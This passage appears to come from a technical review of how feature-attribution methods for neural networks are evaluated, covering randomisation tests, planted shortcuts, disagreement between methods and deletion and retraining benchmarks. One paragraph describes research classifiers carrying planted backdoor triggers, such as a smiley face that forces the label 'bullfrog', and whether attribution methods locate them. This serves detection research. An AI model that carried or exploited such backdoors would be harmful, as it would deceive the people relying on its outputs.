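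### Results depend on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures may explain Guided Backprop's failure. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so an untrained network's map may highlight the digit because nothing else is there. A trained network should also use the digit, so the two networks' maps can look alike even if the method tracks the model perfectly.

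Researchers designed tasks for which the correct maps should differ between networks. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which pictures were incomplete. On intact digits, its Guided Backprop maps clearly differed from those of an untrained network. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each picture, then trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided Backprop and plain gradients each highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. Both methods also highlighted the relevant image in pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, when only the espresso determined the label.

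Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, the practice that the randomisation tests were meant to replace. Still, it refutes the claim that Guided Backprop never depends on the model. For ordinary photographs with one central object, though, a user still couldn't tell a trained network from an untrained one by looking at the map. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate methods, since both pass on suitable tasks. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, similarly concludes that a failure concerns a particular combination of method, network and task.

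### Noise passes the test

A low similarity score can also reward a useless map. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove this for SSIM. The formula for a pair of patches, one from each map, contains this factor:

(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

Here C is a small constant, and the covariance measures how much the two patches vary together. If the scores are random noise, the expected covariance is zero, which leaves only C in the numerator. If both variances are 0.05 and C is 0.0009, a common choice for values between 0 and 1, the factor is about 0.009. Binder and colleagues show that, among maps with given average scores and no negative covariance, noise has the lowest expected SSIM. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so some of their success in the test may come from the noise.

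A good map may also change little when layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above can't make the network respond to it, so a correct map should still leave the lake blank. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer. In ResNet-34, which has them, randomising one layer left the outputs for the 1,000 categories strongly correlated with the original ones.

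Strong internal signals also tend to stay influential. A theorem in the same paper considers two groups of signals of the same size, one at least five times as strong as the other, combined by random weights. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is at most about 6%.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test. On three ImageNet networks, they blurred the regions that each method rated highest and recorded how fast the prediction weakened. Guided Backprop, which does badly in the randomisation test, and LRP, which several of the researchers had helped to develop, both clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients. The researchers acknowledge that blurring produces unnatural pictures, so the occlusion test can't settle which method is best. But it is at least run on the trained network,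 whereas the randomisation test relies on a network with randomised weights that nobody would use. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether the map changes, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Why occlusion passes, and what that proves

An occlusion score is, by definition, the drop in the model's output when part of the picture is covered. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls this property Sensitivity-1. The picture can therefore affect the score only through the model's outputs. In the four-region example, an untrained network with 1,000 categories might give "dog" a score of about 0.001 whatever the tester paints grey, and the drop of 0.55 for region 2 would disappear. LIME and Kernel SHAP also work only from outputs, so the picture can affect their scores only in the same way.

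An occlusion map can still mislead because software often stretches the colours to cover the range of scores in each map, so drops of 0.0001 can look as large as drops of 0.5. An untrained network may react slightly more when the tester covers a dog's fur than plain sky, and the stretched map would then show a dog. Printing the size of the drops next to the colours prevents this mistake. Sundararajan and Taly make a similar point about integrated gradients, whose scores add up to almost zero when the network is random, although the rescaled maps don't show it.

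An attribution method must at least depend on the model, but a method that does can still be wrong. A method that reversed the signs of the correct scores would produce maps that change with the weights as much as the correct maps do. Plain gradients pass the test, but *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a simple function for which they miss an important feature. The function's output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays flat. Going from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Occlusion would detect that change, but removing one feature at a time still gives both features a score of zero under the "either" rule.

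### Planting a marker that the model must use

Testing whether an attribution method is accurate requires a model whose reliance on particular features is known. An early benchmark by Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compares attribution maps between models when a feature should matter more to one than to the other. It finds that some methods are more likely than others to highlight unimportant features. But adding a marker to the training data doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a model which can already classify the background perfectly may ignore an added object, even one that predicts the label. In another benchmark, which paired each background with one kind of animal, they found that a trained model was highly accurate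 with the animal alone, the background alone or both, so the correct map for that model is unknown.

Zhou and colleagues removed the doubt about what a model relies on by making the original content useless for prediction. They took photographs of two similar bird species, gave each one of two labels at random, and altered only the photographs with one of those labels, for example by adding a watermark. The birds no longer predict the label, so a model can beat 50% accuracy only by using the alteration. With 200 test pictures, the chance of getting at least 190 right by guessing is below one in 10⁴⁰, so luck is not a realistic explanation for such a score.

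In one test, researchers trained 100 networks on images altered with watermarks, blur, noise, or changes in brightness and hue. Of these networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate, and a correct attribution map for any of those 70 should put nearly all its score inside the altered region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its score there. The altered regions covered an average of 40% of the picture, so a map of random scores would average 40%.

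The measure is strict because it sums the absolute scores of every pixel, so small amounts of noise add up. If the region covers 40% of the picture and its pixels average a score of 1, the pixels outside need to average only 0.3 to lower the region's share of the total to 69%. A person might still notice the bright region on such a map. But SHAP's results also varied a lot with the type of alteration, and someone investigating a real model doesn't know which type to expect.

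The methods often recognised a watermark better when it was present than when its absence led the model to the other label. This matters for any method that removes parts of an image, since masking a blank corner can't restore a missing watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted the watermark's location as correct for both labels. They also varied how visible the alterations were. SHAP found larger watermarks more easily, but no method reliably found faint alterations, which people most need help finding.

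In a further experiment, the researchers kept the original label with probability r, so the birds became useful again for predicting the label as r rose from 0.5 to 1. Suppose a model is always right with the alteration and right at most a fraction r of the time without it. By Shapley's rule, the alteration should then get at least 1.5 − r of the credit, which is 70% at r = 0.8. SHAP is supposed to estimate Shapley values, but its scores followed the expected decline as r rose only for watermarks, not for the other alterations.

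In their test on text, they gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network learned the rule with over 97% accuracy. Attention weights record how strongly a network draws on each word, and some researchers read them as explanations. The articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

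*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 attribution methods on image classifiers with planted trojans, also called backdoors. One network labelled almost any photograph "bullfrog" if it contained a trigger, in this case a smiley face. The benchmark ran each method on pictures containing triggers and compared the resulting maps with the triggers' true locations. Only occlusion consistently came closer to the true locations than a blank map, though a map can fail this comparison and still help a person find the trigger. The task suits occlusion because the trigger is a compact patch, and covering it removes the cause of the wrong answer with no second cue to take its place.

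### Shortcuts made of words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept most of the training data intact, so that their models had to learn the real task as well as the planted rule. They invented words that occur nowhere else, inserted them into copies of real texts and let the words determine the label. The copies enlarged the data by 20%. There were three kinds of rule:

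- **One word.** A single invented word determines the label.
- **Word in context.** The word counts only if another invented word is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Two invented words determine the label by the order in which they appear.

They confirmed the reliance by testing models on new texts where the label followed the rule. Models trained with the rule were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right only half the time. They then tested whether attribution methods ranked the invented words at the top. The table shows the share of those words that each method placed there for film reviews, using BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in sequence.

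| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, context | LSTM, order | BERT, one word | BERT, context | BERT, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

When the rule involved two words, gradients were the best choice for BERT and one of the worst for the LSTM. A method scores 0.50 on this test if it always finds one of the two words and misses the other. Success on one-word rules is also weak evidence that a method will work on pairs, and real shortcuts often involve several words. Sentiment models trained on film reviews, for example, learn to rely on phrases such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the text.

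Small choices in computing the scores mattered as much as the choice of method. The gradient for a word is a list of numbers, and the table uses the length of that list treated as a vector. Averaging the numbers instead lets positive and negative values cancel, and BERT's scores fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. For LIME, replacing words with the token for unknown words worked better than using the mask token in nearly all cases, and deleting words was worse on average. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the mask token did worse because their models hadn't seen it while learning the task. BERT's early training with mask tokens probably helped it in the tests by Hase and colleagues, but it therefore doesn't guarantee that mask tokens are the best replacement. All these results come from one training run per model.

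### Confirming a suspected cue

In the benchmarks above, the researchers knew where the marker was and used its location to score the maps, but a real investigator may not know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how much this matters.

In one study, researchers trained networks to estimate children's developmental stage from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to every training image in the "pre-puberty" group. To test whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays that the network had assigned to other groups. They counted the network as relying on the tag if more than 85% of these switched to "pre-puberty", and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue they studied. They then compared attribution maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM),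 treating scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

| Maps compared | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged X-ray, network that uses the tag, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged X-ray, normal network, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged X-ray, network that uses the tag, against the normal network | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

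The methods highlight the tag when the network uses it (first row), but they also highlight it when the network doesn't (second row). Guided Backprop has the best score in the first row, even though it fails the randomisation test. Plain gradients score 0.65 when the network uses the tag and 0.56 when it doesn't, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. Adebayo and colleagues found similar false alarms with a striped pattern. When the planted cue was a blurred background, all the methods did poorly, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

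All the attribution methods in this study were based on gradients. Occlusion should produce fewer false positives, because covering a tag the network doesn't use changes the output only if the mask itself affects the network.

The check the researchers used to establish the truth is more useful than any of the maps. Someone who suspects that the model relies on the tag can add it to pictures that lack it, remove it from pictures that have it, and count how many predictions change. Zhou and colleagues also say that when the artefact is known, pairs of pictures with and without it are enough.

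### Discovering an unsuspected cue

The third row of the table concerns an investigator who has only untagged X-rays. The 2022 study treats a high score there as a bad sign, because it means the defective network's map looks normal. Guided Backprop scores high, at 0.75. The other two scores are low, so those maps differed between the networks, but that wouldn't necessarily help the investigator. Two sound networks trained separately can also produce different maps, and nothing in a map of an untagged X-ray indicates a tag.

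Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using it. Among people who hadn't been warned about possible artefacts, the median rating for a defective classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each type of explanation, which is not a clear rejection. Among those who had been warned, the median fell to 2 only with TCAV, a method that measures sensitivity to a concept chosen by the user. With SmoothGrad maps it stayed at 3.

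Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people notice. They also criticised the similarity measures, because in a simulated test heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for finding a known cue, while ideal maps scored 1.000. As an alternative, they trained 100 small image classifiers that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not, then trained another network to use their explanations to tell the two groups apart. They tested this network on explanations from classifiers not used in its training.

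With heat maps, this network was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise spread over the whole picture. Guessing would give 50%. The network was also right 84% to 90% of the time on pictures that lacked the cue but belonged to the class associated with it. So the maps differ systematically, even where people see nothing suspicious.

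But the detecting network was trained on 140 labeled classifiers, 70 that used the same cue and 70 that did not. An investigator who has one model and does not suspect a particular cue can't build such a training set. The experiment shows that the information exists, but it does not show how anyone could extract it for a cue that nobody has thought of.

An attribution map also can't highlight a feature that isn't in the image. Casper and colleagues point out that this limit applies to any method that works from existing data. For example, a trojan triggered by a smiley face stays hidden if no test photograph includes one. Their paper therefore also tests methods that generate possible triggers from scratch. These methods found more with less help, but still left much room for improvement.

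To find patterns across a whole dataset, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and compares the average rankings of three models with a statistical test. This can reveal a region that matters suspiciously often, such as a corner where one hospital prints its name, even if a person looking at individual maps might dismiss it. The method works only if the cue appears in roughly the same place each time.

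### From planted cues to natural ones

Planted cues are usually easier to find than natural ones because they tend to predict the label perfectly, occupy one place and have no substitute elsewhere in the input. In Casper and colleagues' trojan experiments, inserted patches triggered the wrong answer in 92% to 98% of cases, while objects that occurred naturally in the photographs, such as a fork or an apple, did so in only 31% to 43%.

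*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tests a method that traces predictions to parts of the training images. The paper varies the strength of a cue by adding a patch to between 0% and 95% of the training images in one class. As the patch became more common, the network mislabelled more pictures of ships with the patch as dogs, and more of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the patch. A benchmark that uses only cues that perfectly mark a class would miss cases where the network relies on a cue occasionally and the map shows it faintly.

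The models can be unnatural too. A network trained on Zhou and colleagues' random labels has learned nothing about birds, while a real classifier mixes useful knowledge with shortcuts. *AttributionLab* (2023) goes further and uses fully synthetic settings, which make the correct answer certain. The paper acknowledges that these settings may seem primitive next to real data and networks, but describes them as a controlled laboratory for finding a method's faults before it is used.

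A method that misses a strong, compact marker is unlikely to find a weak, scattered one, so failing this test is more informative than passing it. There are exceptions, since a planted blur may be harder to locate than a natural watermark. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing a real model, researchers train a similar model that must use a known feature and check that the planned method highlights it. This dry run is more useful the closer the planted feature is to the suspected one in size, strength and visibility.

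Two benchmarks from 2026 edit cues in the input instead of using attribution maps. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. It warns that a cue can predict the right answer without the judge using it. To test whether the judge uses a cue, the benchmark moves it to another place in the agent's record and leaves the error where it was. If the judge's answer changes, the cue caused the change.

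*PragMatch* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can tell a caption that is sarcastic about its picture from one that simply doesn't match it. It masks cues in some caption-picture pairs and inserts misleading cues in others. Masking alone could have hidden Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reliance on the cues, because the model's accuracy on the sarcastic pairs had little room to fall. It was 19.3% before masking and between 8.7% and 21.1% afterwards. Inserting a misleading cue lowered accuracy on the mismatched pairs from 99.3% to between 76% and 88%. A tester who has a particular cue in mind should try both removing it and adding it.

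## When attribution methods disagree

Two attribution methods can rank the features of one prediction in opposite orders even when both work correctly. Consider a model with three inputs:

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.3·x₃

All three inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, so the output is 1.3 for the input and 0 for the baseline.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
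| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The first term is Shrikumar and colleagues' example of an output that stops rising once x₁ + x₂ reaches 1. Gradients and occlusion give both inputs 0, while integrated gradients and Shapley values give each 0.5. The Shapley values are 0.5 because restoring x₁ raises the output by 1 if x₂ is still missing and by 0 if x₂ is already back.

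Feature x₃ therefore ranks first under occlusion and last under Shapley values. Both rankings are correct, because occlusion measures the effect of setting one input to zero, while Shapley values divide the total change among the inputs. Which feature "matters most" depends on which measure one chooses.

### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) named the problem and reported interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who regularly used attribution methods. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often encountered disagreements. All but one thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable, and most instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. One recalled two explanations of a loan refusal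 that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against the refusal.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method ranks the features behind such a refusal by absolute score, largest first, as bankruptcy (+), salary (−), credit score (−) and age (+). Another ranks them as bankruptcy (−), credit score (−), age (+) and salary (−). The first four measures use only the top k features, and in this example k is three.

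| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three found in both lists | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share found in both at the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share found in both with the same sign | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share found in both with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over chosen features, here all four | 0.40 |
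| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both lists put in the same order | 0.67 |

The feature agreement of 0.67 is the lowest possible value, because two sets of three features chosen from four must share at least two.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, plain gradients, and gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. They used news articles, photographs, and two tables. One table has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset), and the other has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants.

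For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Feature agreement was higher than most of the other measures, but it compared each method's top five features out of seven. Two such lists must score at least 0.6, and random lists average 0.71.

The comparison on news articles used the top 11 words, a quarter of the average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but this measure is strict: two methods could give the same 11 words in different orders and score zero. Feature agreement between gradients and gradient × input was 0.61, compared with roughly 0.25 for random lists.

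For the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same image segments, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that feature size may explain the difference, but the two comparisons also involve different methods.

Sarpong and Commey say the 2022 study found a median rank correlation below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. The study reports no such overall median, and its results range from 0.001 to 0.90, so a single figure would leave out most of what it found.

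In the COMPAS results, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This happened even for logistic regression, whose coefficients can be read directly, so hidden complexity in the model can't explain the disagreement there. Suppose two features have coefficients of 2 and 1 and values of 0.5 and 3. Gradients rank the first feature higher because its coefficient is larger. Gradient × input multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value, which gives 1 for the first feature and 3 for the second, so it ranks the second higher. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same ranking as gradient × input.

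### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of COMPAS explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. For each pair of methods, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers chose the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation. Even so, participants said in 68% of their responses that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

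When asked which explanation they would rely on, participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in only 7%. About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. A further 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Intuition is an especially poor guide in an audit, because an explanation that reveals an unexpected cue will look less plausible than one that misses it.

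Fourteen participants said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

### Errors, and differences in definition

Several rankings can be faithful to the same model, as in the three-feature example, so attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Order in the Court* (2021) questions the assumption that there is one true explanation, which would mean that at most one of several conflicting methods is close to right. Krishna and colleagues make this assumption and treat disagreement as a defect when they suggest that it may grow with a model's complexity because each method then produces a different false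 explanation.

Some disagreement still plainly comes from error. *Order in the Court* reports an average rank correlation of only 0.28 between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, two fast ways to approximate Shapley values. If both use the same baseline and output, they are approximating the same values, so at least one must be inaccurate.

The measure used to compare methods can also make them appear to disagree. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) points out that similar explanations can have uncorrelated rankings. Suppose two methods score ten words, rank the same two first and second, and give the other eight scores close to zero. If the methods rank those eight in opposite orders, the rank correlation over all ten words is −0.02, even though the methods agree on which words matter.

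Sarpong and Commey regard most disagreement between methods as expected, because the methods calculate different quantities. They propose that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a replacement, a path and a way of altering the input. Otherwise, they write, it "reflects the choices, not the model". They also cite Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that disagreement is unavoidable, but that theorem does not compare methods. It applies to both integrated gradients and Shapley values, which agree exactly in the three-feature example.

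The principle is a useful warning, but it is too strong. Occlusion and Shapley values use the same baseline in the example and differ only in which combinations of features they remove. They would give identical scores for a model that only added up its features. The gap between 0 and 0.5 for x₁ therefore shows that the effect of x₁ in this model depends on x₂.

### Finding regions where methods agree

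Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, make this idea exact for methods that mask features. Once the output and the feature units are fixed, they attribute disagreement to two sources: the replacement, and how much of the interaction between features each method counts. They distinguish three effects:

- The pure effect is the change when the feature returns to a fully masked input. For x₁ it is 1.
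- The partial effect is the Shapley value. For x₁ it is 0.5.
- The full effect is the change when the feature leaves an intact input, as in occlusion. For x₁ it is 0.

They prove that any two of these effects that use the same replacement differ by a weighted sum of interactions. If two methods count interactions in the same way but one uses marginal replacement and the other conditional, the difference comes from dependence between the features in the data.

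GRANITE uses these results to split the data into regions where the methods agree better. One of the test models predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Rentals peaked in the rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so an average effect of the hour described neither type of day. Splitting the data by working day and hour removed much of the disagreement. For a model built from decision trees, 4% of the original disagreement between pure and full effects remained after three levels of splitting.

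The regions are easiest to interpret when effects change abruptly, since smooth changes may need many small regions. Even when methods agree within a region, their scores describe only the model's behavior there. In the three-feature example, suppose each input can be 0 or 1 and the tester looks only at cases where x₂ is 1, taking replacements from those cases too. Changing x₁ then has no effect, and x₂ never varies, so every masking method gives both a score of zero. The influence of x₂ shows up only in a comparison with the cases where x₂ is 0. A report of regional scores should therefore state the region.

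### Stability depends on the model and the method

Some researchers compare models by how stable their explanations are. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) show that the result can depend on the attribution method. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's attribution maps before and after fine-tuning. To measure stability, they divided the area highlighted in both maps by the area highlighted in either. They used 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

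| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. The paper describes this as a complete reversal, but only the top two change places.

Elangovan and Ting accept that different methods may measure different things, and argue that a claim of stability should then either name its method or hold across several. This follows from their results. They also recommend DenseNet201 where explanations matter, because its two scores are nearly equal, but this is harder to justify. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so an accurate map may have to change too, while an edge detector would score a perfect 1 because it ignores the network.

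### Training models so that methods agree

Another remedy is to train the model so that its explanations agree. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) added a training penalty for low correlation between plain gradients and integrated gradients. On a housing dataset, pairwise rank agreement between the two rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not include, rose from 56% to 79%. On another dataset, the penalty lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

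Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the training had increased agreement by making the methods' scores meaningless. They added random features to the data and counted how often an explanation ranked one among its top five. For LIME on electricity data, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% with the penalty, so the extra agreement did not come from ranking random features highly. Linearity alone does not explain the result either. The models trained with the penalty were closer to linear, which would make gradients and integrated gradients agree more, but making models more linear in another way barely improved agreement.

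Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between attribution methods does not alone make a model easier to interpret. Their remedy also requires training a new model, so it can't resolve a disagreement about a model already in use.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Attribution methods that share a replacement value can all be wrong in the same way, even when they agree. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.1 with each prior offence, and a defendant has none. If the replacement is also zero, then occlusion, Shapley values, integrated gradients and gradient × input all give the feature a score of 0. Only the plain gradient, 0.1, shows that the model uses it. A tester who went with the majority would wrongly conclude that the model ignores prior offences. If the tester uses the average as the replacement instead, say three offences, occlusion gives −0.3, correctly showing that the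 clean record lowered the score.

Changing only the value used to fill hidden patches can reverse the sign of an occlusion result. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) ran occlusion on a network that marks flooded areas in radar images. When they filled patches with the lowest value in the image, both water and land appeared to support the prediction, with land usually scoring higher. When they used the average value for land instead, water appeared to count against the prediction in one group of images.

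Schlegel and Hänsch also tested the maps made with the lowest value as the fill by removing the highest-ranked regions first. The predicted flood area stayed about as accurate until they began removing the water. They suggest that the fill, which resembles water, made land look important by creating a false contrast. Adding more methods with the same fill could have increased agreement without correcting the error.

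Agreement between methods is more convincing when they have different weaknesses, for example when several different kinds of mask all cause a large drop. Gradients and occlusion share the weakness of missing redundant features, such as x₁ and x₂.

### How to resolve a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey suggest checking the output, feature units, replacement and approximation error before reporting that two methods disagree. With two further steps, this becomes a procedure for deciding what to conclude:

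1. Confirm that both methods explain the same trained model, output score and feature units. A probability and a raw score can give different rankings, and pixel scores don't correspond to patch scores. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies a separate problem, in which one method gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions.
2. Run both methods with the same replacement. If the disagreement disappears, the replacement caused it, and the tester should choose the one that fits the question. Compare numbers as well as pictures, because *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces some misreadings to the way maps are drawn.
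3. Repeat any method that uses random samples, with more samples and a different seed. Krishna and colleagues could rule out sampling error for Kernel SHAP on COMPAS because seven features have only 128 subsets, and they ran them all.
4. Write down the claim and choose the quantity that would test it.
5. Run the model on the inputs where the competing explanations predict different results.

The fourth step usually settles the matter. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that even tests of faithfulness conflict because they make different choices about what an explanation claims and which comparisons bear on it. In the three-feature example, each claim has its own test:

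| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A slight change in x₁ would change the output | Gradient | False, the slope is 0 |
| Removing x₁ alone would lower the output | Occlusion | False, the drop is 0 |
| x₁ deserves part of the credit for the rise from the baseline | Shapley value | True, 0.5 of 1.3 |
| The model uses neither x₁ nor x₂ | Remove both | False, the drop is 1 |

The last test takes one extra run and shows why the methods disagreed, but none of the four methods in the first table includes it as a separate score.

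The same approach works for the disputed bankruptcy. The tester can replace the bankruptcy record with a clean one, leave the rest of the application alone and see whether the refusal score falls. If it does, the bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, at least for that change. If the score stays the same, the tester should also change entries that carry similar information, such as missed payments, since they may be hiding the bankruptcy's effect as x₂ hides the effect of x₁.

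## Ranking attribution methods by masking what they highlight

When attribution methods disagree, researchers often choose between them by masking. They remove the features each method ranks highest and see which method's features lower the model's score fastest when removed. This works on any trained model, without planting a marker first. But it depends on the same replacements that can distort an occlusion map, and attempts to fix this have produced several conflicting rankings of methods.

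### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features of one input by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the top-ranked feature, run the model and record the score for the label it originally predicted.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until every feature is gone.
4. Average the recorded scores. A low average is good, because it means that the score fell early.

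An insertion test starts with everything masked and restores the features in the same order, so a high average is good. In the four-region photograph of the dog, the occlusion map ranks the regions 2, 3, 1, 4. With some plausible values for combinations not given earlier, the curves are:

| Regions replaced or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
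| Insertion | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

If both tests use the same replacement, insertion is the same as deleting the lowest-ranked features first and reading the curve backwards. A map with the opposite ranking (4, 1, 3, 2) would therefore have a deletion average of 0.71, much worse than 0.35. Both tests use only the order of the scores, so a map that gave region 2 a score of 0.05 and the others lower scores in the same order would do as well as one that gave region 2 a score of 0.55.

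### How the same distortion can enter twice

Suppose a classifier doesn't rely on the pale wall in an image, but its score falls when a black square covers part of that wall. An occlusion map made with black squares would mark the wall as important. The map would then do well on a deletion test that also uses black squares, because the classifier's score falls as soon as the tester covers the wall. A map that correctly marked the wall as unimportant would do worse. If the test uses the same patches and fill as the occlusion map, its first step repeats a measurement the map already contains, the largest drop that any single patch can cause.

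Masking can also understate a feature's importance. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, give the example of a classifier that tells black cats from white cats. Painting part of a black cat black doesn't remove the blackness, so the classifier's score for "black cat" may stay high or even rise. An occlusion map made with black patches would therefore miss the fur, and a deletion test using the same patches wouldn't penalise the map for missing it.

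A method can also score well by optimising for the test. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study that optimised the deletion score directly. The resulting removal orders changed the prediction as much as possible but did not reflect how the model works.

### Remove and retrain

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which retrains the model on masked pictures so that the masked test pictures resemble its training data. For every picture in the training and test sets, they replaced the pixels that a method ranked highest with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measured its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Lower accuracy is better, because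 removing the pixels that a good method ranks highest should make the pictures harder to classify.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" reports tests of 18 attribution methods and variants on three collections of photographs, ImageNet, Food 101 and Birdsnap. Each test removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels, and five ResNet-50 networks were trained for each setting.

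Removing pixels at random showed why retraining matters. The original ImageNet network was 76.68% accurate on intact pictures but only 0.5% accurate when a random 90% of the pixels were missing. A network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

The table shows the accuracy of the retrained ImageNet networks, in percent.

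| Ranking used to remove pixels | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7 | 69.1 | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 72.9 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| Plain gradient | 72.9 | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
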